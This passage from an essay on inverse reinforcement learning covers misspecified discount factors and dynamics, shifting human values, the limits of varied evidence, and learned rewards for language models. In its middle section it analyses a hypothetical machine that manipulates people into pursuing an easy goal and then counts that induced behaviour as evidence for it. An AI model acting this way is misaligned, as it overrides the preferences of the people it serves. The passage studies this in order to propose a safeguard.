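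A wrong discount factor is more dangerous. Suppose two people can go to C directly or through B, and both get a reward of 1 for the first step toward B. The second person also loses 95 on that step and gains 100 on the next. If both value the next step's reward at 95% of its size, the loss and the gain cancel, so the two people behave identically.

An observer must therefore infer the same reward for both. If the observer wrongly assumes a discount factor of 0.9, the repayment is worth only 90. Then the first person's true reward favors B by 1, while the second person's favors the direct route by 4, so the inferred reward can't agree with both.

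Skalse and Abate's example of wrong dynamics is a grid with a slippery floor. An agent that tries to move right goes straight right, diagonally up-right, or diagonally down-right, with equal probability. One reward function gives 1 for any of these moves. Another gives −1 for going straight right and 2 for each diagonal. Both average 1, so if moves to the left have the opposite rewards, an agent on the slippery floor would behave the same under either. On a dry floor, where every move goes straight, the agent would go right under the first reward function and left under the second.

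Skalse and Abate prove that if the learner has the discount factor or the transition probabilities even slightly wrong, it can't guarantee any bound below 0.5 on the distance between the learned reward and the true one. This holds even if the learner then acts in the environment where it observed the person. A small error in the observed policy, such as one caused by limited data, can be just as harmful. Two opposite rewards that are both close to zero produce nearly the same random behavior, so a few unusual choices could make the learner pick the wrong one. Requiring rewards to have a minimum size doesn't prevent this, because a large reward can consist mostly of shaping that has no effect on behavior.

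These are worst-case results, so a single badly matched pair of rewards is enough to rule out a guarantee. In the example with B and C, the cost and repayment had to be about a hundred times larger than the preference at stake. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* describes experiments by Chan and colleagues in which a wrong model of human behavior caused large errors, but a more accurate model reduced them. Better models of human behavior can therefore probably improve IRL, even though they can't provide a guarantee.

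Restricting the possible rewards also helps. A state-only reward can't assign different rewards to straight and diagonal moves, so the problem in the slippery-floor example wouldn't arise. But the restriction works only if it allows the true reward, and people care about how someone achieves a result as well as the result.

### Does the reward stay the same?

The simulated experiments made the third step true by definition, since the source and target environments shared a reward. We can't assume that people's values stay the same as their circumstances change over years. Someone who moves to a city may come to like living there, and it is hard to say whether the move revealed an old preference or created a new one.

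A machine that acts on people can also change what they appear to want. Armstrong and Mindermann give the example of manipulative advertising, where a system might conclude that people really like a product because they bought it after seeing the advertisement. They model a machine that can leave a person alone or make the person act as if pursuing some other reward. After the machine intervenes, the person's behavior could mean either that they wanted this all along or that the machine overrode what they wanted.

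Uncertainty about human preferences doesn't always prevent such interference. Suppose that leaving a person alone is worth 5, while making them pursue a goal that is very easy to satisfy is worth 4.9 if this overrides their preferences and 20 if it doesn't. Even if the machine assigns a 99% probability to overriding them, the expected value of interfering is 0.99 × 4.9 + 0.01 × 20, or about 5.05, so it interferes. Russell's second principle therefore needs a further safeguard, such as a rule that behavior the machine has induced can't count as evidence in favor of inducing it.

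### Would more evidence help?

One reply is that human behavior resembles demonstrations under varied dynamics, because people change jobs, move house and respond to new prices. Russell illustrated IRL with an observer watching a cricket walk over various terrains.

Demonstrations from several environments can remove the shaping ambiguity, but only if the learner knows how the demonstrator chooses. In the two-action example, a demonstrator who wants to reach G switches from mostly L to mostly R when an engineer swaps the controls. A demonstrator who wants to reach B but tends to choose the worse action would make the same switch. So the observer can't tell from the second environment which destination the demonstrator wants, unless the observer assumes that people tend to choose what they prefer.

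Armstrong and Mindermann illustrate a similar problem with a poker game. Alice holds a full house, and only one unlikely pair of cards would give Bob a better hand, but Bob has been betting very confidently. When Alice calls, she may want to win money and expect to win because the odds favor her. Or she may be attracted to Bob, take his confidence as a sign that he has the better hand, and want to flatter him by letting him win. Her call is rational in either case, but the two rewards are exact opposites.

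One could watch Alice play when she knows Bob's cards. If she calls with the better hand, most people would conclude that she wants the money. Armstrong and Mindermann agree that this works for human observers, but point out that they already assume a great deal about how people think. Observing people in varied circumstances is therefore most useful when combined with a few such assumptions. The observations also need to include circumstances like the new ones, and past behavior can't directly show how people would choose among options that have never existed.

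Another approach is to ask people what they want. Skalse and Abate recommend combining IRL with other sources of data, and cite work in which a program learned to play Atari games from both demonstrations and human comparisons. In the maze with the moved wall, a reward learned from comparisons did far better than AIRL's. But those comparisons were generated from the true reward, so they had none of the inconsistencies of human answers.

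Answering a question is also behavior, and people's answers can change with the order of the questions, so learning from answers requires a separate model of human error. Answers and observed choices can still correct each other if their errors differ. For example, a smoker's purchases suggest a preference for cigarettes, but the same person may say that they wish they could quit. The machine could at least infer from this disagreement that one of its models is wrong.

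A third possibility is that a machine doesn't need to learn the whole reward. The reward recovered for the disabled ant was imperfect but still got it moving. Similarly, a household robot could be useful if it learned that its owner dislikes broken dishes and spilled water, even if it missed many finer preferences.

This is a good argument where the missing preferences matter little or people can correct the machine. It is weaker where a missing preference becomes important only after circumstances change, because the earlier behavior would not have shown that it was missing. A small example is the ants that flipped over in Qureshi and colleagues' tests, perhaps because their reward left out the cost of large motor commands. The researchers could measure the shortfall only because they had the true reward. Skalse and Abate suggest planning methods that allow for a mistaken reward, for instance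 by avoiding side effects. These methods would reduce the damage but would not reveal what was missing.

### Rewards learned for language models

Developers of language models also choose between copying demonstrations and inferring a reward from them. Supervised fine-tuning on expert answers is behavioral cloning in which the state is the text so far and the action is the next token (a word or part of a word). *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) calls cloning the most straightforward way to use such demonstrations.

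*Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) states that IRL generalizes better, because a model with a learned reward can depart from the demonstrations while still following the expert's intent. In support, it cites a theoretical result that cloning's loss can grow with the square of the task's length. That result is about compounding errors, which occur even when the dynamics stay the same, so it isn't evidence about new circumstances.

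When a language model only writes text, the dynamics can't change, because adding a token always produces the old text plus that token. New circumstances are then new prompts, which are new starting states, like the rearranged blocks in MAGICAL. The dynamics can change once the model uses tools or talks with people, because the next state then depends on how the tools or people respond.

*Beyond Imitation* (2025) shows that under standard assumptions, supervised fine-tuning is equivalent to a form of IRL. It then extracts a reward for each token and uses it to train the model further. Like log π, a reward derived from a cloned policy contains little information about the expert that the policy didn't already have, so any improvement would more likely come from the additional training.

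Learned rewards for language models can also become unreliable as the policy changes. *Learning to Reason from Reference Samples Alone* (2026) notes that a model's outputs may move outside the range a fixed reward model was trained on. Its method learns a reward from reference answers and updates the reward and the policy together. This may keep the reward accurate during training, but a reward that needs continual correction against reference answers is hard to reuse in situations that have no reference answers.

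The clearest numerical result comes from an experiment with flawed demonstrators in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026). A language model has to solve arithmetic problems by calling up to five tools, such as "add" and "divide". Each of up to five demonstrators can use one tool correctly and makes a wrong call whenever the problem requires another. The paper tests whether the learned reward ranks a correct answer above one with at most a single error.

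A reward learned by maximum-entropy IRL from the combined demonstrations passed this test 32.3% of the time on average, below the 50% that a constant reward would score. When all five demonstrators are included, four of them get any given tool wrong, so the most common call is a mistake and the learner treats it as the preferred one. The guarantee for Boltzmann-rational learners does not hold in this situation.

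In all of these results, the tools behaved as they had in the demonstrations. Arithmetic would be convenient for testing a change in the tools, because the right answers are known. For example, researchers could make the subtraction tool take its two numbers in the opposite order. A cloned model would keep making the old calls and get wrong answers. A reward for reaching the right answer would still be valid, but a reward for making the old calls would fail just as the cloned model did.
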